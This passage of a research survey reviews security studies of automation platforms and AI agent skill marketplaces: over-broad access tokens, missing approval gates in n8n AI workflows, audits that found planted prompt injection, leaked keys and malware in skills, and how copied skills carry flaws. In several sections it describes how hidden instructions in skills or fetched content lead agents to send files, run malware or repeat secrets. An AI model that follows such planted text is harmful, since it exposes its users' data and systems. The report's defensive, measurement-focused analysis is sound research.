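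Bastys proposed that IFTTT limit each recipe to either private or public data, so that private data cannot be sent to a public destination. This would also block some harmless recipes, such as one that sends private information in an email with a company logo. Bastys therefore built a monitor that tracks where private data goes while a recipe's filter code runs. In a test on 60 recipes, the monitor caught all 30 insecure ones and raised one false alarm.

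### More access than any recipe needed

A harmless recipe also leaves the platform with permission to act in the user's accounts. When a user connects a service such as Google Drive, the service gives IFTTT an access token, a string of characters that works like a key. IFTTT used one token per service for all of a user's recipes, so that people didn't have to approve each recipe separately. The token therefore had to allow anything IFTTT's recipes might do with that service.

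Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled-IFTTT*, found that many tokens were broader still. They couldn't see IFTTT's own tokens, so they obtained equivalent ones, in some cases by setting up an app that requested the same permissions. They then tried each service's functions with a valid token and again with an invalid one, and compared the replies to see which functions the valid token unlocked.

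Researchers tested 24 services and found that 18 of them (75 percent) had given IFTTT access to functions that none of its triggers or actions used. For example, IFTTT's token for Google Drive could delete files, although IFTTT offered no recipe step for deleting them. The token for Particle, which makes small programmable chips, could replace the software on a user's chip. The sample included all 16 testable services for physical devices and some of the most popular other services. Because it wasn't random, the 75 percent figure may not hold for IFTTT as a whole.

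Users could do little about this. The team examined the permission screens of 128 services, and 122 let users only accept everything or refuse. Picking a more carefully written recipe wouldn't have helped, just as a carefully written n8n template doesn't narrow the Gmail permissions that n8n's built-in connection requests.

Unused access does no damage by itself. The danger is that somebody breaks into the platform and steals the tokens of millions of users at once. In a later paper, *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2018), Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues designed a system in which stolen tokens would be far less useful. Suppose a user wants an email whenever someone adds an item to a shopping list:

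1. The user connects the shopping list and the email account through an app on their phone. The app keeps the broad tokens and never sends them to the platform.
2. When the user creates the rule, the app obtains two narrow tokens and passes them to the platform. One works only for new items on the list, and the other only for sending this email to this address.
3. When someone adds an item, the shopping list service signs a message with the item, the time and the user's ID. The platform forwards the message to the email service along with the narrow token.
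4. The email service checks the signature, the time and the details of the rule, and sends the email only if everything matches.

An attacker who broke into the platform could run only the rules that users had already made, and only when the trigger had really occurred. In tests, the checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each run and reduced the number of rules the system could process per second by 2.5 percent.

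The main obstacle is that Google, Dropbox and every other connected service would have to change its software. The design also doesn't stop a thief from reading data as it passes through the platform, though LazyTAP, a later system mentioned in *Fixing the Dripping TAP* (2024), a talk on the security of these platforms, limits how much data the platform receives. Nor does the design fix unsafe recipes. With a narrow token, the wallpaper recipe would still let strangers change the wallpaper, but nothing else. This is an improvement on a broad token, but it doesn't solve the problem that Surbatovich and colleagues measured.

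### What did researchers test on Zapier?

None of the percentages above come from Zapier. Fernandes and colleagues argued that their findings apply there too, because Zapier and IFTTT share the same basic design. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't measure how much access Zapier's tokens gave. They did run a version of their safer system through Zapier, which forwarded the signed messages correctly. That showed their design could work with Zapier, but the test didn't measure how risky Zapier's existing automations were.

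Researchers attacked Zapier directly in two studies, both times on test accounts. Bastys got the invisible-image attack to work there and on Microsoft Flow. The attack needed only some formatting in the text of an email, so it didn't help that Zapier displays custom code as a separate step, which makes it easier to notice than IFTTT's filter code. Zapier reviewed apps before publication, but Bastys decided against submitting a deliberately insecure one, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have caught it.

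In the other direct test, *SandTrap* (2021), Ahmadpanah, Hedin and colleagues examined IFTTT, Zapier and the open-source platform Node-RED. On Zapier, they set up two automations in one account. One was harmless and emailed the size of each new Dropbox file. The other had no access to Dropbox, but its code could still steal the files because Zapier sometimes ran both in the same environment. Zapier traced this to a bug in how it stored data between runs.

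The theft worked only between automations belonging to the same user, and at the time Zapier didn't let people publish automations that contained code. So an attacker would have had to persuade someone to paste in malicious code from a forum. Ahmadpanah and colleagues thought this was realistic, and the Stack Overflow studies give little reason to doubt it.

The flaw the researchers found on IFTTT was much worse. IFTTT ran many users' filter code in the same process, and malicious code could break out of its restrictions and collect data from other people's recipes for up to 30 minutes at a time. Even users who had turned on only harmless recipes were at risk. The researchers confirmed the attack with made-up data on their own copy of the relevant part of IFTTT's system. IFTTT called the flaw critical and issued a patch within days. The researchers got around that patch and later found a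 more limited attack on the next version, which IFTTT also fixed. Because these were bugs in the platform, users didn't have to change their recipes.

Node-RED is the most similar of the three platforms to n8n. People can run it on their own computers, its automations are JSON files, and those automations depend on packages that anyone can publish without review. Ahmadpanah and colleagues labelled the steps in the 100 most popular packages and estimated that malicious package authors could steal private data in 70 percent of automations and tamper with data in 76 percent. Like the 30 percent on IFTTT, these figures refer to automations in which an attack was possible.

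One published Node-RED automation controlled the pumps and tanks of a water utility. It stored the water levels in variables that every other package in the same installation could change. A malicious package could have altered those readings to keep a pump from starting or stopping.

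## Which security settings do shared AI workflows and agent skills contain?

An IFTTT recipe does the same thing every time, so researchers could judge it mostly by its trigger and action. An n8n workflow with an AI step is harder to judge, because a model decides what to write and an outsider's text may influence that decision. The workflow's safety depends largely on what the template's author put between the model and the outside world, and public n8n templates rarely put a person there. Agent skills raise other concerns, such as what they download, how much access they take and whether they contain somebody's passwords.

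### From the model to an outside action

Tang and colleagues collected public n8n templates that use a language model and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left the 6,003 workflows in their study. They wanted to know how often a model's output can reach an outside action, such as sending an email, posting to Slack or writing to a database, and whether anyone has to approve it first. Their program worked from the JSON files:

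1. It labelled the nodes that run a model, take an outside action, ask a person for approval, or handle workflow logic such as branching and checking.
2. Starting from each model node, it followed the connections forward for up to six steps.
3. When it reached an outside action, it recorded whether the path was direct, passed through workflow logic or passed through a person's approval.
4. It gave the whole workflow a single label. One path with approval was enough to label the workflow as approved by a person. Otherwise, one path through workflow logic was enough to label it as logic.

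For example, a model node connected straight to Slack is a direct path. If the author puts an "if" node between the model and Gmail, the path goes through workflow logic.

| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| Workflow logic only | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing detected | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
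| No traceable model node | 372 | 6.20% |

Some of these workflows have no outside action to approve. Among the 4,268 in which the model's output reaches an outside action, about 4 percent have an approval gate.

The labelling rule makes some workflows look safer than they are. If a workflow requires approval before posting to a website but emails customers without it, it still counts as approved by a person. A workflow with one direct path and one path through an "if" node counts as logic, so the share of workflows with at least one direct path is probably higher than 26.52 percent.

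Other choices make the workflows look riskier. The program may have missed draft steps like the one in Supira's template, and it treated many kinds of action alike. It counted adding a summary to the user's own spreadsheet as an outside action, just like emailing a stranger, though the spreadsheet entry will rarely hurt anyone.

The 41.80 percent figure is the hardest to interpret, because "workflow logic" ranges from real safety checks to nodes that tidy up the model's answer. Tang and colleagues describe an invoice-tracking template with several such steps. When someone uploads an invoice to Slack, the workflow extracts the text and a Claude model identifies details such as the vendor and the amount due. The workflow then repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. If the case is ambiguous, it asks a person in Slack whether to mark the invoice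 as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

These checks mostly catch answers that are malformed, duplicated or inconsistent with the records. If the model reads $1,900 as $9,100 and nothing else looks odd, the wrong amount could enter the database unnoticed. A manipulated answer could also get through if it was neatly formatted.

### An approval gate that handles silence

"Production AI Playbook: Human Oversight", which Tang and colleagues use as an example, is one of the few templates with a full approval gate. Someone submits content through a form, and a model improves it. The workflow then sends the result to a reviewer by Slack or email and waits. It publishes the content if the reviewer approves, follows a separate path if the reviewer rejects it, and passes the request to a manager if nobody answers in time.

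This pattern is safe for two reasons. The reviewer sees the text after the model has finished with it, so they approve what the workflow will publish. The workflow also doesn't publish if the reviewer fails to reply, which matters because reviewers go on holiday and miss messages. A gate that published after an hour without a reply would look similar in the editor but offer much less protection.

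An approval gate takes more work to set up because the user has to connect a channel for approvals and decide who reviews the content and who takes over if the reviewer doesn't respond. A template that publishes straight away requires none of this, which may be one reason authors who want an easy demonstration leave approval out. The gate also works only if the reviewer reads each post, and someone who approves forty a day may stop doing so.

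### When the model's step goes wrong

Error handling was more common than approval but still appeared in a minority of workflows. Tang and colleagues found at least one error setting in 1,829 workflows, about 30 percent. Many of these settings were unrelated to the model. To find the related ones, the program traced back from each setting to the first model, tool or other error handler, and counted the setting only if that was a model. That left 684 workflows, or 11 percent of the total.

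Even those 684 may not fail safely. Across all the workflows, the most common error settings made n8n continue after an error, send the error down another path, try again or produce output even when a step returned none. Only 111 of the 5,383 settings were nodes that stop the workflow with an error. Continuing is sensible when a weather lookup fails in a morning newsletter, but if the failed step was supposed to check the model's answer, the answer may go out unchecked.

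Error handling also does little about an answer that is fluent but wrong. If a stranger's email leads the model to write a promise of payment, n8n still treats the model step as successful, so the error handling doesn't run.

### Designs are not the same as use

All of these figures describe how people designed their public templates. Tang and colleagues couldn't see the workflows running, and they point out that public templates are often tutorials and demonstrations. The workflows that businesses rely on are mostly private. An author may omit approval to keep an example short, and a company may add it before using the workflow on real customers.

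Each design also counts once, however many people imported it. The 2.78 percent therefore doesn't measure the share of running automations that have an approval gate. It is still relevant to newcomers, because they import public templates.

The study measured approval and error handling, but not how many webhooks lacked a login or how many templates asked for too much access. Evidence on those is more anecdotal. In the forum post *I built an n8n workflow that audits other n8n workflows*, a user who had imported many community templates lists recurring problems, including webhooks connected directly to Gmail, keys written into web-request nodes, and AI agents that could act on other services with no person involved. The user built a checker that searches a template's JSON for such patterns before the template is activated. One reply suggested separating a node that reads Gmail from one that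 sends, since the risks differ. The poster does not say how many templates had each problem, and warns that the checker will miss things.

The danger from text written by outsiders is better documented. Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Comment and Control* that such text could hijack 4,174 workflows on GitHub and eight n8n templates, many of them built on the same shared components.

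### What is wrong with a quarter of agent skills?

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They collected the skills in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 percent of the skills, using a broad definition that covers deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous in some circumstances.

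Two automatic scanners first checked the skills' code and instructions and picked out 12,847 skills. A Claude model then read each of these in full and confirmed a problem in 8,126. To test the method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. Of the skills the method flagged in this test, 86.7 percent were vulnerable, and it found 82.5 percent of all the vulnerable ones. False alarms and missed cases therefore partly cancel out in the total. Allowing for these errors and for the model's inconsistency between runs, Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23 and 30 percent of skills are vulnerable.

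| Category | Share of skills | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 13.3% | A script collects the user's keys and sends them to an outside address |
| Privilege escalation | 11.8% | The skill asks for more access than its purpose requires |
| Supply chain risks | 7.4% | The skill installs outside packages without fixing their versions |
| Prompt injection | 0.7% | A hidden comment tells the agent to send files to a stranger |

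The shares add up to more than 26.1 percent because 44 percent of the vulnerable skills had problems in at least two categories. In this table, prompt injection means instructions that a skill's author planted, not text that arrives later in an email or web page. It may be more common than 0.7 percent, since a skill consists largely of instructions and harmful instructions can be worded to look harmless.

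Liu and colleagues also ranked the patterns by severity:

- **High:** 5.2 percent of skills had a pattern such as disguised code or hidden instructions.
- **Medium:** 8.1 percent had nothing worse than an ambiguous pattern, such as sending data to an outside address.
- **Low:** 12.8 percent had only poor habits, such as unpinned packages or excessive permissions.

About half of the vulnerable skills had only low-severity problems. Liu and colleagues think these problems often come from copying templates, though they didn't trace the source of each skill's settings.

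The ranking behind the 5.2 percent figure depends on the type of pattern, not the skill author's intent, so the figure isn't the share of malicious skills. When the researchers reviewed the 87 most suspicious skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23. The others did dangerous things that could have had an innocent explanation. Skills for testing a system's security, for example, have to search for passwords, and the scanners flagged 67.4 percent of them. Without that group, the overall share of vulnerable skills falls to 24.8 percent. As with the disputed IFTTT percentages, the number of possible harms is much higher than the number of likely ones.

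### Are skills with scripts more dangerous?

Liu and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 40.6 percent of skills that included scripts and 24.2 percent of skills that consisted only of instructions. Skills with scripts were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to be vulnerable (40.6 divided by 24.2). Liu and colleagues describe them as 2.12 times more likely, but that number is an odds ratio, which compares the number of vulnerable skills per safe skill in each group.

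The difference is still large, but scripts may not explain all of it. Skills longer than 500 lines were also more likely to be vulnerable, with an odds ratio of 2.14. Longer skills have more places for mistakes and more text for a scanner to flag, and skills with scripts may tend to be longer.

Avoiding skills with scripts wouldn't keep a newcomer safe either. Only 11.5 percent of the skills had scripts, so roughly four in five vulnerable skills consisted of instructions alone. An agent can do damage by following a sentence in SKILL.md, just as it can by running a program.

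### The skills that had already disappeared

Liu and colleagues initially found 42,447 listed skills but had to exclude 7,353 (17.3 percent) because their GitHub projects no longer existed. People delete projects for ordinary reasons, but malicious skills are more likely to disappear because users report them and platforms remove them. The remaining skills are therefore probably safer than the full set that people had been able to install.

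Counting the deleted skills could change the high-severity figure considerably. If a fifth of them had a high-severity pattern, the share would rise from 5.2 to about 8 percent, ignoring any duplicates among them. Nobody knows the real proportion. The original figure was more relevant for someone choosing a skill in December 2025, because the deleted skills were no longer available. People who had installed one earlier could still have it on their computers.

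### The audit of 3,984 skills

A few weeks later, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk studied a different marketplace, ClawHub, which has skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* covers 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and includes the 100 most-used skills on another site, skills.sh. The researchers found that 534 skills (13.4 percent) had at least one critical problem: prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. They confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand.

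When Snyk (2026) first announced the results in February, it reported that 1,467 skills, or 36.82 percent, had a flaw of any severity. Its headline, "Snyk Finds Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", misdescribes both figures. Snyk's table shows prompt injection in 2.6 percent of ClawHub skills, and many of the 1,467 skills were carelessly written or exposed to risk, not malicious.

The broader count is still useful because it includes things a user might want to know about a harmless skill. On ClawHub, 17.7 percent of skills fetched content that strangers could have written, such as web pages or social media posts. Fetching such content is often the skill's whole purpose, but it gives strangers a way to reach the agent. Some of these skills were also among the 8.7 percent that had direct access to money, for instance through a trading account.

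A few skills also fetched new instructions while running. For example, a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, tells the agent to check regularly for a newer version of the skill's instructions and download it. The copied skill therefore works like an unpinned reference. Whoever controls Moltbook's server can change what every user's agent does without asking users again, even if they read and approved the original file.

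None of the 100 popular skills on skills.sh had a critical problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is partly because users and curators favour better skills, but they compared the top of one marketplace with the whole of another. They also warn that people can inflate download numbers and that some malicious skills had many downloads before ClawHub removed them.

The lower figure in February (13.4 percent, against 26.1 percent in December) doesn't show that skills became safer, because the two teams looked at different marketplaces and counted different things as problems. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also found that scanners often disagree even about the same skill. But the December and February teams both found careless practices far more often than confirmed attacks.

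### Keys left in templates

Some template authors accidentally publish their own API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use an online service on somebody's account. Anyone who opens the file can then use that account, and the owner may have to pay the charges.

In April 2026, an automated audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *n8n-skills* (2026), found such a key in a collection of n8n templates packaged as an agent skill. The template generates social media posts for car repair businesses. Its author had typed a key for the image service Freepik into the header of a web-request node, where n8n warns that keys may be left behind. The audit doesn't establish whether the key still worked. If it did, a newcomer could have used the template without creating a Freepik account and would have had no reason to wonder who was paying. The audit also found several templates in the collection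 that passed Gmail messages, WhatsApp messages or web pages to a model without clearly separating that content from the instructions.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP and found keys, passwords or similar secrets written into 107 of them, or 0.6 percent. One web-scraping skill included its developer's own login cookie as the default, so everyone who used the skill would send requests as that developer.

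Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found secrets in 34 ClawHub skills, also less than 1 percent. Snyk had given a much higher figure, 10.9 percent, in its February announcement, but this may be a copying mistake because it is identical to Snyk's figure for suspicious downloads. Holzbauer and colleagues tested the secrets they found in 238,180 skills, and only 12 still worked. Working keys therefore seem to be rare in skills, although a single one can leave its owner with a large bill.

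Skills exposed their users' keys more often than their authors'. Chen and colleagues gave skills fake keys and ran them in Claude Code, sometimes with a malicious instruction hidden in a page that the skill would read. They found 352 skills that revealed secrets in their output, mostly because the author had left in a line that prints them for testing. A Google Workspace skill, for example, printed the tokens that give access to the user's Google account. A key printed by an ordinary program might appear only on the user's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the model reads the output, and an attacker can instruct the model to repeat it.

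Chen and colleagues also saw signs that an AI assistant had helped develop 72 percent of the skills with built-in secrets. They suggest that coding assistants are spreading the habit. This is plausible, but the figure alone doesn't show it, because people who write skills for AI agents probably use AI assistants for most of their code. Researchers would need to compare these skills with ones that contain no secrets to find out whether assistants make such leaks more likely.

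After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, developers dealt with 91.6 percent of the built-in secrets. But the researchers still found the same secrets in more than 50 forks, which are separate copies of a project on GitHub. Deleting a published key from the original file leaves it working in every copy, so the author needs to cancel it with the service that issued it.

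## How do agent skills spread by copying, and do their flaws spread with them?

Someone who finds a useful agent skill on GitHub can copy its folder into their own project. About half of the skill files there are exact copies of other files, and people copy whole collections far more often than single skills. An exact copy of a file contains all its flaws. But many skills that closely resemble a flawed one don't share the flaw, so similarity is only a reason to check for it.

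### How many skills are copies?

For *GitSkills* (2026), Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues collected SKILL.md files from GitHub's public repositories in July 2026. A repository holds a project's files and their change history. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, so the team split the search into file-size ranges narrow enough to retrieve every result. They found 3,797,117 files in 282,200 repositories, while GitHub had estimated only about 349,000 files.

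These files contained 1,877,981 distinct texts, so 50.5 percent of the files repeated another file byte for byte. GitHub's search leaves out private repositories and most forks, so the real number of copies is higher. Two identical SKILL.md files can have different scripts in their folders. Destefanis and colleagues recorded the rest of the folder for only one copy of each text, so their data don't show how often this happens.

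Marketplaces contain fewer copies than GitHub. *SkillCenter* (2026) counted near-duplicates, which share at least 80 percent of their text fragments, in a library of 216,938 skills from several sources. Near-duplicates made up 11.5 percent of the whole library and about 5 percent of the skills from ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace. Marketplaces probably have fewer because a skill needs only one listing there, while GitHub also holds the copies that people put in their own projects.

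### Working out who copied from whom

The files in GitSkills show which repositories had a skill in July, but not which had it first. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) recovered the dates when repositories acquired skills from commits, the changes recorded on GitHub. The resulting network covers 2,193,119 adoptions over ten months, each being one repository acquiring one skill.

Seddik rebuilt the network in five steps:

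1. Keep SKILL.md files that have a valid header and first appeared in or after October 2025, when Anthropic introduced the format. Leave out forks.
2. Date each adoption by the first commit that contains the skill, but never earlier than the repository's creation, since a repository can include older history from elsewhere.
3. Join the edited versions of a skill into one lineage.
4. Find commits that added ten or more skills at once. If a single repository already had at least half of the skills that existed before the commit, treat it as the source.
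5. Count a skill as passed on if the source had it first. Treat every other adoption as individual, with no source.

Suppose a developer adds 40 skills in one commit. Thirty of them already existed elsewhere, and one older repository has 25 of those. Seddik's method treats that repository as the source of the 25 skills and counts the other 15 as individual adoptions. Following such links, Seddik traced one skill, web-design-guidelines, to 972 repositories over 12 generations of copies.

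Some installation programs record where and when they fetched a skill, so Seddik could check the method against 1,534 such records. The reconstructed date was within a week of the recorded one in 94.6 percent of cases, and the recorded source had the skill earlier in 99.1 percent. But the method named that source in only 26.7 percent. Many repositories may hold the same skill, and the method picks the one with the most skills in common, usually a catalog that gathers other people's work.

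The dates are therefore much more reliable than the links between particular repositories. Seddik concludes that the source figures describe distribution, not authorship, because the maintainers of a catalog at the centre of the network may have written none of its skills. The network also shows distribution only approximately. The method favours large collections, which could make copying look more concentrated than it is.

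### Whole catalogs from a few sources

Most repositories (64.2 percent) shared no skills with any other. The rest formed 50 communities of at least 100 repositories each, organised around topics. People copied bundles of ten or more skills, or entire catalogs, far more often than single skills.

This matters for security because someone who wants one skill for making slides may copy sixty and read only that one, and the agent can then use any of them.

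Skill repositories vary widely in size. In the dataset for *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), one repository contributed 17,284 of the 138,133 distinct skills, while 47 percent of repositories contributed only one.

People tend to copy from repositories that others have already copied from. Seddik fitted a model of how people choose a source for a bundle, using each repository's size, age, stars and past copies. The coefficient on the logarithm of past copies was 1.64. With natural logarithms, a repository with twice as many past copies has about three times the odds of being the next source (2^1.64 ≈ 3.1), other things being equal. By contrast, an individual skill with twice as many adopters gains fewer than twice as many new ones.

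GitHub stars, which users give to repositories they like, barely help identify the main sources of copied skills. Seddik ranked repositories by how much others had copied from them before April 2026, and separately by stars. The ranking by past copying identified 4.0 times as many later copies as the ranking by stars. Most of the top sources without stars were ordinary projects that a newcomer would have no reason to notice. People can also run campaigns to add fake stars.

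A snapshot of which repositories hold which skills is also misleading about where the skills came from. Seddik took the 20 repositories that looked like the biggest sources in a snapshot and credited each only with the skills it had held first. Only seven stayed in the top 20, and most of the other 13 were large collections that had added skills late.

To describe how unevenly adopters pass skills on, Seddik used the negative binomial distribution, which epidemiologists use for diseases that a few people spread to many others. A smaller value of k means more uneven spread, and Seddik's estimate was 0.086. If adopters pass on an average of m copies, the share who pass on none is P(0). With an illustrative average of one onward copy:

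```text
P(0) = (1 + m/k)^(-k)
     = (1 + 1/0.086)^(-0.086)
     ≈ 0.80
```

About 80 percent of adopters would not pass a skill on. Under a Poisson distribution, in which every adopter has the same expected number of onward copies, the share would be 37 percent. Because the overall average is one copy per adopter, the 20 percent who do pass a skill on would average about five copies each, compared with 1.6 under Poisson.

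The true average must be below one, because each adoption has at most one source and many have none. If the average were half a copy, about 85 percent would pass nothing on. But part of the unevenness comes from the method, which assigns no source when someone adds fewer than ten skills at once. A repository that people copy from one skill at a time therefore seems to pass on nothing.

Where a flaw occurs probably greatly affects how far it spreads. An unsafe script that someone adds to a skill in their own project will most likely stay there, but the same script in a popular catalog could reach hundreds of repositories, including many whose owners never looked at that skill.

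### Finding copies that people have changed

Searching for exact matches misses a copy if a single word has changed. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe SkillReuse, a program that looks for clones, meaning skills so similar that copying is likely. It splits each SKILL.md file into its header, prose and code, then compares the words in each part, giving rare words more weight. It also compares the full texts and layout features such as the number of code blocks. A statistical model combines the results into a probability that two skills are clones.

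Separate scores help when an author has changed only part of a skill. One skill for testing websites had 26 blocks of code. Another author moved the code into separate files and linked to them, so the two SKILL.md files had no code in common. But SkillReuse recognised the two skills as clones. Their headers were almost identical, and the second still named the first skill's author.

In a test, SkillReuse found 139 of 150 clone pairs and wrongly flagged 7 of 150 unrelated pairs. It did somewhat worse on a larger, harder set. Zhu and colleagues then applied it with a stricter threshold to 137,470 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace.

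| Finding on SkillsMP | Result |
|---|---|
| Skills with at least one clone | 91,792 (66.8%) |
| Exact duplicates | 20,016 (14.6%) |
| Clone pairs | 1,059,923 |
| Clone pairs with different authors | 1,010,480 (95.3%) |

Without the ten largest accounts, the share of skills with a clone fell from 66.8 to 56.1 percent, so the cloning isn't mainly due to a few accounts that republish other people's skills in bulk. The share also depends on how similar two skills must be to count as clones, and it rose to 89 percent with the loosest threshold.

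False matches are a bigger worry. SkillReuse compared about five billion pairs in full. If it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, 500,000 of its matches would be false, nearly half of the total. A test with 150 unrelated pairs is too small to detect such a low error rate. The real rate may be much lower, because most skills on a marketplace have obviously different subjects. But SkillReuse linked 61,651 skills into one cluster, and they can't all be versions of the same skill. Such a cluster can form when one skill resembles a second, the second resembles a third, and so on.

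The 95.3 percent figure counts pairs, so widely copied skills have a large influence on it. If 100 authors each publish a copy of one skill, they create 4,950 pairs, while an author who publishes two similar skills creates one. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 95.3 percent of copying is between different authors.

Similarity between two skills doesn't show who copied whom, or whether anyone did. Their authors may have used the same documentation or asked an AI assistant for the same thing. Among SkillsMP skills with the same name, 97 percent of pairs differed in some way, but some of those authors may have chosen the same name independently. Gao and colleagues looked only at skills in ordinary projects that they could match to a registry entry, and found that 70.3 percent of the pairs were nearly word for word the same.

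### Do the clones have the same flaws?

Zhu and colleagues searched the SkillsMP skills for six kinds of code associated with security weaknesses and found 938 skills with at least one. Of these, 760 had a clone. The clone links from those 760 led to 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors. The team then checked each link to see whether the related skill contained the same kind of code.

| Kind of code | Skills at the start | Clone links | Links that kept it |
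|---|---|---|---|
| Attack scripts for web pages | 613 | 10,224 | 15% |
| SQL injection attacks | 232 | 5,723 | 22% |
| Commands that give a stranger remote control | 37 | 338 | 48% |
| Built-in passwords or keys | 72 | 687 | 12% |
| Code that could run a stranger's command | 24 | 210 | 10% |
| Code that runs user input as a program | 64 | 1,379 | 8% |
| All, without double counting | 938 | 16,587 | 16% |

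The first three kinds are often there on purpose. For example, a security-testing skill called "Linux Privilege Escalation" included commands that give remote control of a computer, and so did eight of its 22 clones. The next three kinds look more like authors' mistakes, and only 8 to 12 percent of their links kept the pattern.

The other 84 percent may lack the flaw without anyone having removed it. A clone may be older than the skill where the search started, or both may descend from a version that never had the flaw. Some links may also be false matches. The 16 percent figure measures how often similar skills share a pattern, not the chance that a flaw survives copying.

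Closely related skills did not always share malware. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed a password-stealing program from ClawHavoc, a malware campaign of January 2026. Some had close relatives, with clone scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but only three clone links kept the malicious command. The attackers had hidden it in otherwise legitimate skills, so a harmless skill could look almost identical to a malicious one. Removing every close relative would have taken down the work of many innocent authors.

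*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 569 of them. That looks like mass uploading by a few attackers, so a large family of malicious skills doesn't necessarily mean that users are passing malware to each other.

Attackers can also make a copy harmful after people have started using it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how attackers created an imitation of a real project's repository on July 2, 2026. Its skills were clean when they first appeared on the skills.sh marketplace, but on July 11 the attackers added instructions to download and run malware. Two people could therefore have copied the same skill from the same address a week apart, and only one would have received those instructions. GitHub and the marketplace's owner later removed the repository and its listings, but Zenity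 Labs warns that copies of the instructions may remain elsewhere.

### Do risky skills spread less?

Seddik's network provides some evidence that flaws spread with copied skills. Seddik flagged skills that included executable files, pre-approved the use of tools, or gave instructions for risky actions. The flagged skills reached 28.6 percent of repositories, compared with an expected 41.1 percent when Seddik assigned the flags to skills at random.

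One explanation is that people avoid skills that ask for a lot of access. Another is that skills with scripts do specialised jobs that fewer people need. Flagged skills may also be copied together. If 100 people copy one catalog containing ten flagged skills, those skills will reach 100 repositories. If the ten skills are in separate catalogs, each copied by 100 people, they could reach 1,000. Each skill would have 100 copies in both cases, but the random comparison would make the first group look less widespread.

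The flags also mark what a skill can do, not whether it is unsafe. A well-written skill with a script is flagged, while one that sends private data to a public page might not be. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that dangerous skills spread more easily than others. But even at 28.6 percent of repositories, powerful skills are not rare.

Flawed skills on ClawHub seem to be slightly more popular than others. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checked the site's 48,682 skills for accidental flaws and confirmed by hand that 381 had at least one serious kind, such as code that could run a stranger's command. The median flawed skill had 1,154 downloads, compared with 1,041 for ClawHub as a whole. Flawed skills were also more likely than other skills containing code to be among the most-downloaded tenth.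 Automatic copying by other sites inflates download counts, but installation counts showed the same pattern.

The difference is small, and longer skills with more functions may both attract more users and contain more mistakes. Still, the difference suggests that users weren't avoiding these flaws, probably because they couldn't see them. A request for broad permissions is often written in plain words at the top of a skill, but an unsafe line in a script is much harder for a newcomer to spot.

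### What an exact copy includes

Li and colleagues also found flaws that clearly did spread by copying. One author put the same 127-line list of software packages, each pinned to an exact version, into 40 skills. Some of those versions had publicly known vulnerabilities. The list accounted for 1,092 of the 1,350 such outdated Python package versions that Li and colleagues counted across ClawHub.

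Most of these vulnerabilities probably did little harm. A skill may list a package that it never uses, or use only the package's safe functions. Text from the agent could reach the vulnerable code in only 3 percent of the skills with a known vulnerability in a package.

In another case, four nearly identical copies of a business travel skill had the same flaw in a script. The script inserted details such as a city name, unchecked, into a command for the computer's shell, the program that runs typed commands. If the agent took the city name from an email, a stranger could put a command in its place, and the shell might run it. Copying had also preserved the skill's instructions, which told the agent to use other scripts, so an agent that followed the instructions wouldn't normally run this one. Someone who later edited those instructions could expose the flaw without changing the script.

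Such duplicates are fairly common on ClawHub, where Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills. About a fifth of the groups included skills by more than one author. That is far below the 95.3 percent on SkillsMP, partly because Li and colleagues counted groups instead of pairs and required closer matches. Much of the duplication on ClawHub seems to come from authors reusing their own work, including its mistakes.

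Flaws also spread by copying in ordinary software. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) found 17,314 commits in which programmers had copied files with known vulnerabilities into another project. In most cases, they copied a whole software package, which is closer to copying a skill folder than to rewriting a borrowed idea.

Someone who copies a skill's whole folder also copies its permissions, its outdated packages and any key left in a script. The copy often has no record of where it came from, as with code from Stack Overflow. In a separate sample of copied files, He and colleagues found a documented origin for only 4.3 percent and a version for 2 percent. Without these records, the original author can't easily find and warn the people who have a copy.

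## What do people change after copying, and do later fixes reach them?

Someone who has copied a flawed agent skill can remove the flaw by editing the copy, or by updating it once the author has fixed the original. Most people leave the text largely unchanged, and only about a fifth of copies are updated to follow later changes to their source. Copied code files are fixed more often, but the repairs typically take more than a year.

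### Most copies stay as they were

Gao and colleagues matched names and text to link 2,462 skills for software work in ordinary GitHub projects to originals on the skills.sh registry. They left out forks, large collections and projects with fewer than ten stars.

| What people did with the copy | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted it almost word for word | 1,841 | 74.8% |
| Altered it on adoption | 621 | 25.2% |
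| Changed it at least once afterwards | 1,167 | 47.4% |
| Never changed it afterwards | 1,295 | 52.6% |

"Almost word for word" means the copy's text was at least 99 percent similar to the original. The last two rows cover changes to any file in the skill's folder after adoption, up to 4 May 2026.

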